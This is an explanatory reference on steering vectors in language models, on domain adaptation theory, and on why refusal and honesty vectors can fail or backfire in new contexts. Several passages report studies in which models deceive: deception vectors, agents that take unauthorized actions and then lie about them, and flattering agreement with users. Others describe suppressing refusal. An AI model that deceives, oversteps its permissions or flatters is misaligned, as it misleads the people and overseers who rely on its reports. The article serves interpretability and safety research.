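# Predicting when a steering vector built in one context will damage behavior in another

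## What a steering vector is and how it can fail outside its source context

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while it generates text, in order to change its behavior. For example, one vector makes a chat model refuse requests it would normally answer, and another makes it report honestly when it would otherwise have lied. The method needs no retraining and adds almost no computation, but researchers need examples to build the vector, and people rarely use it on those same prompts later. The prompts, task and format used to build a vector are its source context, and the ones it is later used with are its target context. A vector that works well in its source context can have no effect in the target context, have the opposite effect, change some other behavior or make the output unusable.

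### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, often several thousand. The list passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Part of this computation, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, while the rest processes each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given layer and token are the activations. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activations into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

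A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a steering vector is a direction in that space. Steering rests on a widely held hypothesis that models represent many concepts, such as harmfulness or truth, as directions. If so, moving the activations along a concept's direction should strengthen or weaken that concept in the model.

### Building a vector

The usual recipe is the difference of means. The researcher collects two sets of prompts, one that shows a behavior and one that lacks it, runs the model on both, and records the activations at one layer and one token position. The vector is the average of the first set minus the average of the second:

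v = mean activation (behavior present) − mean activation (behavior absent)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, leaving everything that differs between them on average, which may include more than the behavior. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two options, A and B, and shuffled which letter carried the target behavior so that the vector would not just encode a letter. A poor choice of contrast can ruin the result. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction for correct answers, which they used to score candidate answers rather than to steer. When they contrasted correct answers with blank ones, they got a direction for having an answer at all, and on Gemma-2-2B it picked the right option 27.6% of the time. Contrasting correct with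 incorrect answers raised that to 66.5%.

The layer matters, and researchers mostly find it by trial. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on held-out examples and settled on layer 13 for one model and layer 21 for another. Token position matters too. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes earlier work that found a direction for harmfulness at the tokens of an instruction and a separate direction for refusal at the tokens just after it. The best position for steering can also be a poor one for detection. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) built deception vectors, which are honesty vectors with the sign flipped, for Llama-3.1-70B. These vectors steered best when they came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations) detected uninstructed deception with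 only 53% accuracy, where 50% is chance. Its accuracy on the tokens of the response was 93%.

The last choice is how hard to push. If h is the original activation, the steered one is

h′ = h + αv

and α is the steering strength, also known as the coefficient or dose. There is no common unit for it. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scale v to length one and then multiply by a factor that evens out differences between layers; others add the raw difference. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, needed top strengths between 13 and 77 for most models and 4,096 for Gemma-3-12B. A strength of 8 in one paper therefore tells a reader nothing about a strength of 8 in another.

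Tan and colleagues measure how well a vector works by scoring how strongly the model favors the target option over the alternative at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitting a straight line to the scores. The slope of that line is the steerability. A steep positive slope means the vector moves the model toward the target option as intended, a flat slope means it has no effect, and a negative slope means it moves the model toward the alternative.

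### Refusal vectors and honesty vectors

The commonly used refusal vector comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. For each set, they averaged the activations at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, where a model has read the request but not yet begun its reply. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave a candidate vector for each pairing of layer and token. Using a small validation set, they chose the candidate that best induced refusal when added and best removed it when erased, while otherwise changing the model little. With the vector added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Erasing differs from adding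 a negative amount because it removes only as much of the direction as each activation contains. These models refuse nearly all harmful instructions and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the vector may represent some of both harmfulness and refusal. Difference of means is still the standard method in late 2026, though *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts refused with non-refused prompts directly.

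Honesty vectors are a more varied group. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave a model true statements, with instructions to be honest in one condition and dishonest in the other. They paired the resulting activations and took the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most, rather than their average. Adding this direction made models tell the truth where they had been lying, and subtracting it made an honest model lie, for instance about the highest mountain in the world.

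In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) built a vector from answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each attention head, one of the small parallel units that make up attention, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. They kept the heads where the probe did best (48 in their main setting) and added to each the mean activation for true answers minus the mean for false ones. On Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, a combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

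These two vectors come from different ideas, so the label "honesty vector" is not very informative unless one knows which contrast produced it. Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods, from an honest model, which asserts what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. Li and colleagues contrasted true with false, while Zou and colleagues contrasted instructed honesty with instructed dishonesty. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) uses another contrast, the difference between whole honest and deceptive runs of an agent. Adding that difference to runs that looked likely to turn deceptive raised honest outcomes from 50.0% to 71.6%.

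### Four ways the context can change

In the mildest change, the task stays the same and only the wording around it differs, such as a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), a new persona, or an added sentence. Tan and colleagues tested shifts of this kind. Luikham tested one with an honesty vector taken from scenarios that told the model to deceive. Subtracting the vector while the model answered scenarios that only gave it a motive to deceive lowered the score for deceptive omission from 49.7 to 17.4 on a 100-point scale.

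Moving a vector to a new task or dataset is a larger change. Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA vector to three other question sets without retuning. Accuracy rose modestly, from 46.6% to 51.3% on real search queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia and from 35.7% to 40.2% on academic exam questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports bigger gains on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75% and 81%, with smaller gains on the question types furthest from the source.

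The deployment format also affects how a vector works. Researchers usually calibrate a vector on single questions in a chat, while users increasingly run the same models as agents, which call tools, read the results and act over many turns. Pinto measured the strength at which a refusal vector reaches half its full effect. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in an agent; for Llama-3.1-8B it was 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in an agent. A strength calibrated in chat is therefore too strong for the Qwen agent and too weak for the Llama agent. However, a new format does not always cause damage. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) applied existing honesty vectors in a game where one of four agents knows which room is deadly and may keep quiet about it. Steering that agent cut its deception to 0%.

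The fourth change of context is measuring a new behavior, which can happen even when the prompts stay the same. The steered behavior is the one a vector is meant to change, and a measured behavior is any behavior whose change someone records. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) suppressed refusal and then tested moral judgment, where performance dropped by up to 26%. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered a model away from flattering agreement with its user and also tested correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. Agreement with those fell by 20%. A test with only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model already rejected them.

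### Four outcomes

The simplest failure is that the vector has no effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a cue in the prompt, which are closely related to the honesty vector. On Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from every dataset worked on the question set GPQA, but steering did not work consistently on any other dataset. A vector can also fail to change a behavior that it detects well. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of agents that take unauthorized actions and then lie about them, the directions that best detected a lie did not reduce lying when added as steering vectors.

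Reversal means that steering moves a behavior opposite to the intended direction. It can happen in some cases even when the average result is good. A separate honesty vector in *The Agent Knew* cut the share of false reports from 0.71 to 0.44 across 110 episodes. Thirty reports changed from lies to non-lies, and nine changed the other way. Some of the nine may be ordinary variation between generations, but Tan and colleagues found inputs with negative steerability in every behavior they examined.

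A side effect is a change that steering one behavior causes in another. As Li and colleagues increased the strength of their truthfulness vector, the model gave more true answers, but it also said "I have no comment" more often, which is seldom useful even though it is never false.

Below, "catastrophic" failure means collapse, the loss of most of a model's competence, coherence or safety behavior. Pinto applied a refusal vector at a strength of 30 to OLMo-2-7B running as an agent. The refusal response reached 0.995, close to perfect, but only 23% of the outputs were still coherent, a failure that the refusal score alone would not have shown. At a strength of 43, the response was back at about zero and 1% of outputs were coherent.

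Steering can severely damage a model's accuracy without turning its output into gibberish. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports results for a model steered with a refusal feature, an internal direction found by a separate network that breaks activations into parts. The model's accuracy on four-option exam questions fell from 89% to 41% in marketing and from 74% to 26% in professional medicine. The medicine score is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

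### Asymmetric failure

Failure between two contexts or behaviors, A and B, is asymmetric when a vector from A harms B but a vector from B leaves A unharmed or helps it. Ong and colleagues found an example in Gemma-3-4B. Steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Unequal benefit is a weaker finding than asymmetric failure. When Luikham's prompts instructed the model to fabricate, the fabrication score was 92.8. Subtracting the vector from instructed deception lowered it to 6.9, and subtracting the one from uninstructed deception lowered it to 37.8. Each vector reduced deception in the other setting, so the benefits were unequal but neither vector did harm. A claim of asymmetric failure also requires showing that each vector works in its source context at a suitable strength, because a vector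 too weak to change the behavior it was built for will leave every other behavior unharmed too.

Cosine similarity, the most popular warning sign, cannot capture asymmetry between contexts. It measures how closely two directions align, from −1 to 1, and is the same whichever vector comes first. Ong and colleagues point out that any symmetric measure must make the same prediction both ways. Probes show a similar asymmetry. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusing harmful requests with refusing questions the model cannot answer. The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A probe for the first kind of refusal was 80% to 86% accurate on the second, but a probe for the second was only 58% to 63% accurate on the first.

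Before applying a steering vector in a new context, a developer has the vector, the source data, the unsteered model and usually some unlabeled target prompts. The first question is whether these are enough to predict which outcome will occur, especially collapse. The second is whether tools from domain adaptation can help. This older area of machine learning theory covers a related problem, when a rule learned on one dataset will hold on another, and its measures of distance between datasets might also predict steering damage.

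## What domain adaptation theory says about moving a learned rule to new data

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on one person's email and then gives it to someone else. The second person receives different messages, and nobody has marked which of them are spam. In domain adaptation, the first person's email is the source domain, where the data is labeled, and the second person's is the target domain, where labels are few or absent. The problem is to estimate how often a rule that works in the source domain will be wrong in the target domain. A domain consists of a distribution of inputs (how often each kind of email arrives) and a labeling rule (which emails count as spam).

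In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, as when the new user gets more newsletters. In concept shift, which some papers call posterior drift, the rule itself changes, as when the new user wants the newsletters that the old one marked as spam. The two often occur together. Unlabeled email can reveal covariate shift but not concept shift, and most of the results below involve that difference.

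### The Ben-David bound

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers rules that sort inputs into two classes, and a rule's error is the share of inputs it gets wrong. For every rule h in a chosen family H, such as all linear classifiers,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Anyone who estimates d from samples must add a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

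The source error needs only source data. The second term, d(S, T), is the HΔH-divergence. Take any two rules from H and measure how often they disagree with each other, once on source inputs and once on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of rules produces:

d(S, T) = 2 × max over h, h′ in H of |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

It runs from 0 to 2 and doesn't use labels. A simpler version of the bound compares the two distributions on every possible set of inputs, but nobody can estimate the result reliably from finite samples, and it includes differences that could never affect a rule in H.

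The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H can reach. If λ is large, no rule in H does well on both domains, so finding one that does well on the source doesn't help with the target.

The proof is short. Let h* be the rule that attains λ.

1. Wherever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong there too or the two rules disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
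2. By the definition of the divergence, that disagreement rate is at most the rate on the source plus ½ d(S, T).
3. On the source, the two rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

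### The proxy A-distance

Finding the pair of rules with the largest gap is computationally infeasible for most useful families, so researchers use a substitute called the proxy A-distance. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, give the usual recipe. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1, train a classifier on part of this mixed set to tell the two apart, and measure its error e on the rest. Then

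proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

If the classifier does no better than chance, e is 0.5 and the distance is zero. If it is always right, the distance is 2.

The proxy tends to underestimate the HΔH-divergence. The trained classifier may not be the best one in the family, and even the best one gives only a lower limit on the divergence. The bound requires an upper limit, so putting the proxy into it does not give a valid guarantee, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge.

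Even without that problem, the bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose a rule has a source error of 0.05 and the domain classifier has an error of 0.10. The distance is 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6, and half of that is 0.8, so the bound on target error is 0.85 + λ. A coin toss has an error of 0.5, so a rule that satisfies this bound could be excellent on the target or worse than guessing.

This is roughly what happens on real data. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target. When the source was books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 0.5. Sources further from clothing still gave higher errors on clothing, so the distance was useful for ranking sources.

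An earlier experiment shows how the ranking can fail. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, moved a program that tags words as nouns, verbs and so on from financial news to biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the text:

| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Training loss on source | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
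| Original features (about 3 million) | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Projection learned from words common to both domains | 0.211 | 0.07 | 21.6% |

The two domains were almost perfectly separable with the original features and looked nearly alike after the random projection, yet the original features led to less than half the error. The random projection had removed much of the information needed for tagging along with the differences between the domains. A small distance between domains is therefore evidence of low target error only if the rule also works well on the source.

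### When the distance is zero and the rule still fails

Low source error and a small distance together don't guarantee a low target error either. Suppose the source and target inputs have the same distribution, so e is 0.5 and the distance is zero, but every label is reversed in the target. A rule with a source error of 0.05 then has a target error of 0.95. Any rule that is right about an input in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so every rule's two errors add up to 1. That makes λ equal to 1 and the bound 1.05, so the bound still holds. Only λ reflects the reversed labels, and computing it requires target labels.

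Processing the data can produce reversed labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the inputs are single numbers. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both domains, so λ is 0. Now shift the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1. Both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1 and no classifier can tell them apart, but the source label is 1 in the upper half and the target label is 1 in the lower half. Every rule's errors on the two domains now add up to 1, so the shift has raised λ from 0 to 1.

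λ therefore depends on the representation as well as on the task. A single rule may cover both domains in the raw inputs and no longer exist in a set of features computed from them.

Zhao and colleagues also replace λ with a term that measures concept shift directly. In their bound, target error is at most the sum of source error, a divergence between the input distributions, and the average difference between the source and target labeling rules. The last term is zero under pure covariate shift. This version is easier to interpret, but the new term still depends on the target's labeling rule.

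### The bound is almost the same in both directions

Swapping the source and the target does not change the divergence, because it is the absolute size of a gap. It does not change λ, because λ is a sum of two errors. Only the source error term in the bound depends on direction.

Suppose half the divergence between domains A and B is 0.20 and λ is 0.05. If the rule learned on A has an error of 0.02 there, the bound on its error on B is 0.27. If the rule learned on B has an error of 0.10 there, the bound on its error on A is 0.35. The bounds differ by 0.08 only because the rules' errors on their original domains differ by that amount. Two rules with equal errors on their original domains would get the same bound, even if one transferred perfectly and the other failed, so the bound is little help in predicting the asymmetric failures of steering vectors. The concept-shift term of Zhao and colleagues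 has the same defect. They average the difference between the two labeling rules over source inputs and over target inputs and keep the smaller average, which doesn't change when the domains are swapped.

### Quantities that depend on direction

The simplest directed quantity is the density ratio, which is how common an input is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. The ratio is high for inputs that are common in the target but rare in the source, where the learner had few examples to learn from. It is infinite for target inputs that never occur in the source, in which case the source's support (the set of inputs it can produce) does not cover the target's. Suppose A is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 2 and B over those from 0 to 1. With A as the source and B as the target, the ratio is 2 everywhere in B, but with the roles swapped it is infinite for every input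 above 1.

Density ratios have the opposite weakness to the HΔH-divergence, because they don't depend on which rules are being considered. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, describe source inputs on the surface of one sphere and target inputs on the surface of a larger one with the same center. The domains share no inputs, so density ratios break down. But a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the center transfers without loss, because it uses only an input's direction from the center and not its distance.

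Their own measure, the transfer exponent, compares errors instead of inputs. Call a rule's excess error the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best rule in H for the same domain. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from source to target if, for some constant C and every rule in H,

C × (source excess error) ≥ (target excess error)^ρ

The useful value is the smallest ρ for which this holds. With C = 1 and a source excess error of 0.01, the target excess error is at most 0.01 if ρ is 1, at most 0.1 if ρ is 2, and at most about 0.32 if ρ is 4. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) expresses this in terms of data, with n source examples being about as useful as n^(1/ρ) target examples. If ρ is 2, 10,000 labeled source examples are about as useful as 100 from the target. ρ can also be below 1, in which case source data is more useful than target data, for instance because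 the source has more examples near the boundary between the classes.

The exponent can be small even when the older measures make transfer look hard. In the earlier example, A is spread over 0 to 2 and B over 0 to 1. Let H be all rules that split the line at one point, with the correct split at ½. Going from A to B, every rule's target excess error is at most twice its source excess error, so ρ is 1 and transfer is easy. One of the older divergences is ¼ here. Treating that value as a limit would wrongly imply that no amount of source data can guarantee a target error below ¼.

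The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer. Suppose the correct split is at zero. In B the inputs are evenly spread, while in A they thin out toward zero from above, with a density proportional to the distance from zero. If a learner puts the split at 0.1 instead, its error is proportional to 0.1 on B but only to 0.1² = 0.01 on A. A learner can therefore do well on A but much worse on B, and the exponent from A to B is 2. From B to A it is 1, because a learner who does well on B has placed the split accurately enough for A too. Hanneke and Kpotufe note that symmetric distances, such as the popular A-distance, cannot capture this difference between directions.

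The definition is simplest when the same rule is best in both domains. Otherwise, the result must also include the target excess error of the best source rule, which no amount of source data removes.

*Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) generalizes the exponent to the weak modulus of transfer. For a given level of source excess error, this is the worst target excess error among all rules that do at least that well on the source. It gives the best guarantee available without target labels, but that guarantee can be poor. Suppose two image classifiers are equally accurate on the source, but one relies on the object's shape and the other on the background's color. If backgrounds change in the target, the weak modulus still takes the second classifier's target error into account, because source data cannot rule that classifier out. A few labeled target examples might rule it out, and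 in such cases using both kinds of data works much better than using either alone.

### Impossibility results

None of these quantities determines whether a more sophisticated learner could do better. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) consider any learner that has labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and ask which assumptions are enough for it to succeed.

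Their simplest example places points along a line at equal, tiny intervals. The source is the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target is the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. The domains are so finely interleaved that the divergence for threshold rules is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no point belongs to both domains, so none has two labels. But the rule that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target point, and λ is close to 1.

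The general proof uses two possible targets with the same inputs. Both agree with the source wherever the source has data, but one labels every target input 1 and the other labels every target input 0. A learner receives identical data in both cases, so it must treat them the same way. The errors of any rule it produces add up to 1 across the two targets, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Therefore, for any learner and any amount of data, there is a target on which the learner's error is 50% or more at least half of the time.

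Ben-David and colleagues prove this both for covariate shift with a small divergence and for covariate shift with a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for learning, and also assuming covariate shift adds nothing. They also point out that covariate shift is hard to check in practice. When the space of possible inputs is very large, the same input rarely appears in both samples, and when none does, any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift.

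A second pair of examples concerns reweighting, the common remedy of giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target. The two examples have the same source data and target inputs and differ only in the target labels. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Each available rule predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Without reweighting, the best rule on the source has its threshold at 0.7. If the target labels are all 1, as the source labels in that range suggest, this rule is always wrong on the target, and reweighting brings the error close to zero. If the target labels are all 0, the same rule is always right, and reweighting pushes the error toward 100%.

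These are worst cases, and real tasks are often easier. In *Analysis of Representations*, Ben-David and colleagues expected such constructions not to arise in realistic problems with a rich enough family of rules, because the labeling rule is usually about equally simple in both domains. In the Amazon experiments, λ was small enough to ignore because people praise books and kitchenware in much the same words. That judgment came from knowing what reviews are like, and no statistic of the unlabeled reviews could have supplied it.

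### A lower bound when the mix of labels changes

Zhao and colleagues' example used a specific transformation, but they also prove a result for every method that makes source and target look alike when the labels occur in different proportions in the two domains. Suppose half of the source inputs and 90% of the target inputs have label 1, and the representation makes the two domains indistinguishable. Any rule that uses this representation must then answer 1 equally often in both domains, so its error rates on source and target must add up to at least 40%. For example, a rule that answers 1 half the time is wrong on at least 40% of the target inputs.

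Their theorem extends this to domains that are only partly aligned:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²

D_labels is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label proportions in the two domains, which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. D_features is the same distance between the features, and the theorem applies when D_features is smaller than D_labels. The bound is loose. In the example above, it guarantees only that the combined error is at least about 0.07. When the label proportions match, it guarantees nothing, even for the shifted intervals, where the true combined error is 1.

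The effect appears in practice. Zhao and colleagues applied the method of Ganin and colleagues, which trains a network's features so that a classifier cannot tell source from target, to three datasets of digit images. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten rounds of training and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The method had worked well in the original experiments on reviews and photographs, so aligning the features is often useful, but beyond some point it can do harm that cannot be detected from source accuracy.

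### What unlabeled target data can and cannot reveal

Unlabeled target inputs show how easily the domains can be told apart, which target inputs are rare or missing in the source, and how often two candidate rules disagree on the target. They are also relevant to Hanneke and Kpotufe's marginal transfer exponent, a version of the transfer exponent that replaces each excess error with the rate at which a rule disagrees with the best source rule, so it is directed and does not involve target labels. The marginal transfer exponent limits target error only if the best source rule is also best on the target.

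| Quantity | Changes with direction? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| HΔH-divergence, proxy A-distance | No | Inputs from both domains |
| Density ratio, support coverage | Yes | Inputs from both domains |
| Marginal transfer exponent | Yes | Inputs from both domains and the best source rule |
| λ | No | Inputs and labels from both domains |
| Transfer exponent, weak modulus | Yes | Inputs and labels from both domains |

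Unlabeled data cannot show whether the labels have changed, or what they are in regions the source never covered. Estimating λ means estimating how well some rule does on the target. As Ben-David and colleagues remark, someone with enough labeled target data to do that accurately would not need to adapt a source rule. *Help Me Help You* acknowledges a similar difficulty with the version of the modulus that also counts target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this modulus unknown in advance and impractical to estimate, and instead look for learning procedures that do nearly as well as if it were known.

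### Recent bounds that combine both kinds of shift

Work from 2025 and 2026 covers both covariate shift and concept shift in one bound. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that answer a query after seeing similar labeled examples from a database. The database is the source domain, and the query comes from the target domain. The relative signal strength at an input is the source's distance from an even split between labels, divided by the target's. If label 1 has probability 0.6 in the source and 0.9 in the target, those distances are 0.1 and 0.4, and the relative signal strength is 0.25. It is zero if the domains favor opposite labels or the source never contains the input.

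Choose a minimum strength κ, let ε be the largest share of target inputs that may fall below it, and let r be a limit on the density ratio. Then

target excess error ≤ ε + (r/κ) × source excess error

where excess error now means error above that of the best possible rule of any kind. (The paper writes λ for r, which has nothing to do with Ben-David's λ.) With ε = 0.1, r = 2, κ = 0.5 and a source excess error of 0.01, the bound is 0.14. Most of that is ε, which better source data does not reduce. Zhu and colleagues prove that no learner with only source data can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 across all the pairs of domains that fit these limits. The bound is directed, since swapping the domains in the example above turns a signal strength of 0.25 into 4. But ε and κ depend on target labels.

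Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, start from a flaw in earlier definitions of concept shift. Those definitions compare the source label and the target label of the same input, and where only one domain contains the input, there is nothing to compare. Their solution is to pair each source input with nearby target inputs using optimal transport, a method that finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. The average distance between partners, plus a small adjustment that makes the pairing unique, measures covariate shift. The average difference between the partners' labels measures concept shift. In the revised version, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, the bound is

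target error ≤ source error + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift

where a and b depend on how sharply the rule's output and the loss can change when their inputs change slightly. Unlike the older results, it covers numerical predictions and noisy labels as well as two-way classification.

In tests, the estimated bound followed the true error fairly well. One task, from a competition that thousands of entrants found very hard, was to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. The source was 60 enzyme families, and each of 120 others served as a target. Most of the bounds were just above the actual errors, and concept shift accounted for the failure to generalize. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

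Computing the bound requires labeled data from both domains, along with the source error and the constants a and b. Someone who has labeled target data can measure the rule's target error directly, so the method is better suited to explaining a failure than to forecasting one. The covariate term is also hard to estimate in high-dimensional spaces. Chen and Xia show that the usual estimator gives a large distance between two samples from the same distribution, and they built a corrected one. The bound also does little to distinguish A→B from B→A. Both shift terms are the same in either direction, so only the source error and the particular rule's sensitivity can differ.

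## Why steering is a different problem from classification

A spam filter classifies emails without changing them, and the Ben-David bound limits its error rate on new emails. The same theory covers a probe, which classifies activations without changing them. A steering vector makes no predictions to compare with labels. It changes the model's activations, so its success depends on how later layers process them. A direction can therefore detect a behavior well and still fail to change it, as happened with lying in *The Agent Knew*.

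### The average effect of a vector

The following derivation is original to this reference, though it needs only a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its slope and curvature there. Let m(h) be the score of a measured behavior, such as the log-odds of refusing, when the activation at the steered layer is h. The gradient ∇m(h) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Adding αv changes the score by

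m(h + αv) − m(h) ≈ α ∇m(h)·v + ½ α² vᵀH(h)v

where H(h) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as h moves. Averaging over the activations that occur in a target context T gives

average effect in T ≈ α E_T[∇m]·v + ½ α² E_T[vᵀHv]

For small α, the first term dominates. Its slope, E_T[∇m]·v, is the steerability near zero strength. If a developer adds the vector at several token positions, the gradients at those positions add up.

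The source context determines the steering vector, and the target context determines the average gradient. Let v_A and g_A be the vector and average gradient for context A, and v_B and g_B those for context B. Moving a vector from A to B has a first-order effect of g_B·v_A per unit of strength, and moving one from B to A has a first-order effect of g_A·v_B. The two products share no factor, so they can differ in size and sign.

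Steering research already uses this expansion. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the first-order term to motivate its choice of warning signs. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that the neglected terms grow with the square of the edit's size, and *First-Order Steering* (2026) bounds them while converting small fine-tuned adapters into steering vectors. Experiments are also consistent with the target playing the dominant role. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a vector's effect depended mainly on where the researchers applied it, and some vectors that did nothing in their source context worked elsewhere.

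Steering is easier to predict than classification in one respect. Detecting concept shift requires target labels, but a developer can compute E_T[∇m] from unlabeled target prompts whenever m depends only on the model's output, as it does when m is the log-odds of refusing.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and two behaviors, A and B, each have a vector of length one and an average gradient:

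v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0.6, 0.8)

g_A = (1, −1), g_B = (0.2, 1)

At strength 1, the first-order effects are:

| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with v_A | 1 | 0.2 |
| Steering with v_B | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.12 + 0.8 = 0.92 |

Each vector raises its own behavior. Steering toward A also raises B a little, but steering toward B lowers A, because v_B has a large component along the second coordinate and A falls as that coordinate rises. Ong and colleagues call the off-diagonal entries cross-effects, and they measured pairs with opposite signs in real models. The arithmetic is the same if A and B are one behavior in two contexts, such as refusal in chat and refusal in an agent.

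The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.6. If each gradient were equal to its own vector, both cross-effects would also be 0.6, and cosine similarity would predict them exactly. Here the gradients point in different directions from their vectors, and cosine similarity predicts the wrong sign for one effect.

Testing a vector in its source context does not reveal such problems. The vector (2, 1) has the same effect on A as v_A, because 2 − 1 = 1, but its effect on B is 1.4, seven times that of v_A. The two vectors differ by (1, 1), which has no first-order effect on A because it is at right angles to g_A. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves the general version. To first order, adding any direction that leaves all the model's output scores unchanged does not alter a vector's effect on behavior, so infinitely many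 vectors fit the same observed behavior.

They also tested this on two models and five traits, including truthfulness. Adding a random direction perpendicular to the vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They then compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors from principal components. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the scores they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. These comparisons are between two steered outputs, which would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. The equivalence held on varied prompts, so random extra components are probably mostly harmless. But the extra components a vector picks up from its source data are not random and could matter more in a new context.

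### Steered activations are a third distribution

Domain adaptation compares source inputs with target inputs. Steering adds a third distribution, the target activations shifted by αv. Even if the source and target contexts are identical, so that every distance between them is zero, a large enough α will still ruin the output. A small source–target distance therefore does not guarantee safety, because it leaves out the shifted activations that the later layers receive.

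Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steered activations almost surely match no activation that any prompt produces. The possible prompts are countable, so their activations are countably many points in a continuous space, and a shifted point has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them. The proof covers difference-of-means vectors. But it concerns only exact matches, so it applies even to shifts far too small to change a single word, and the practical question is how far steering moves the activations.

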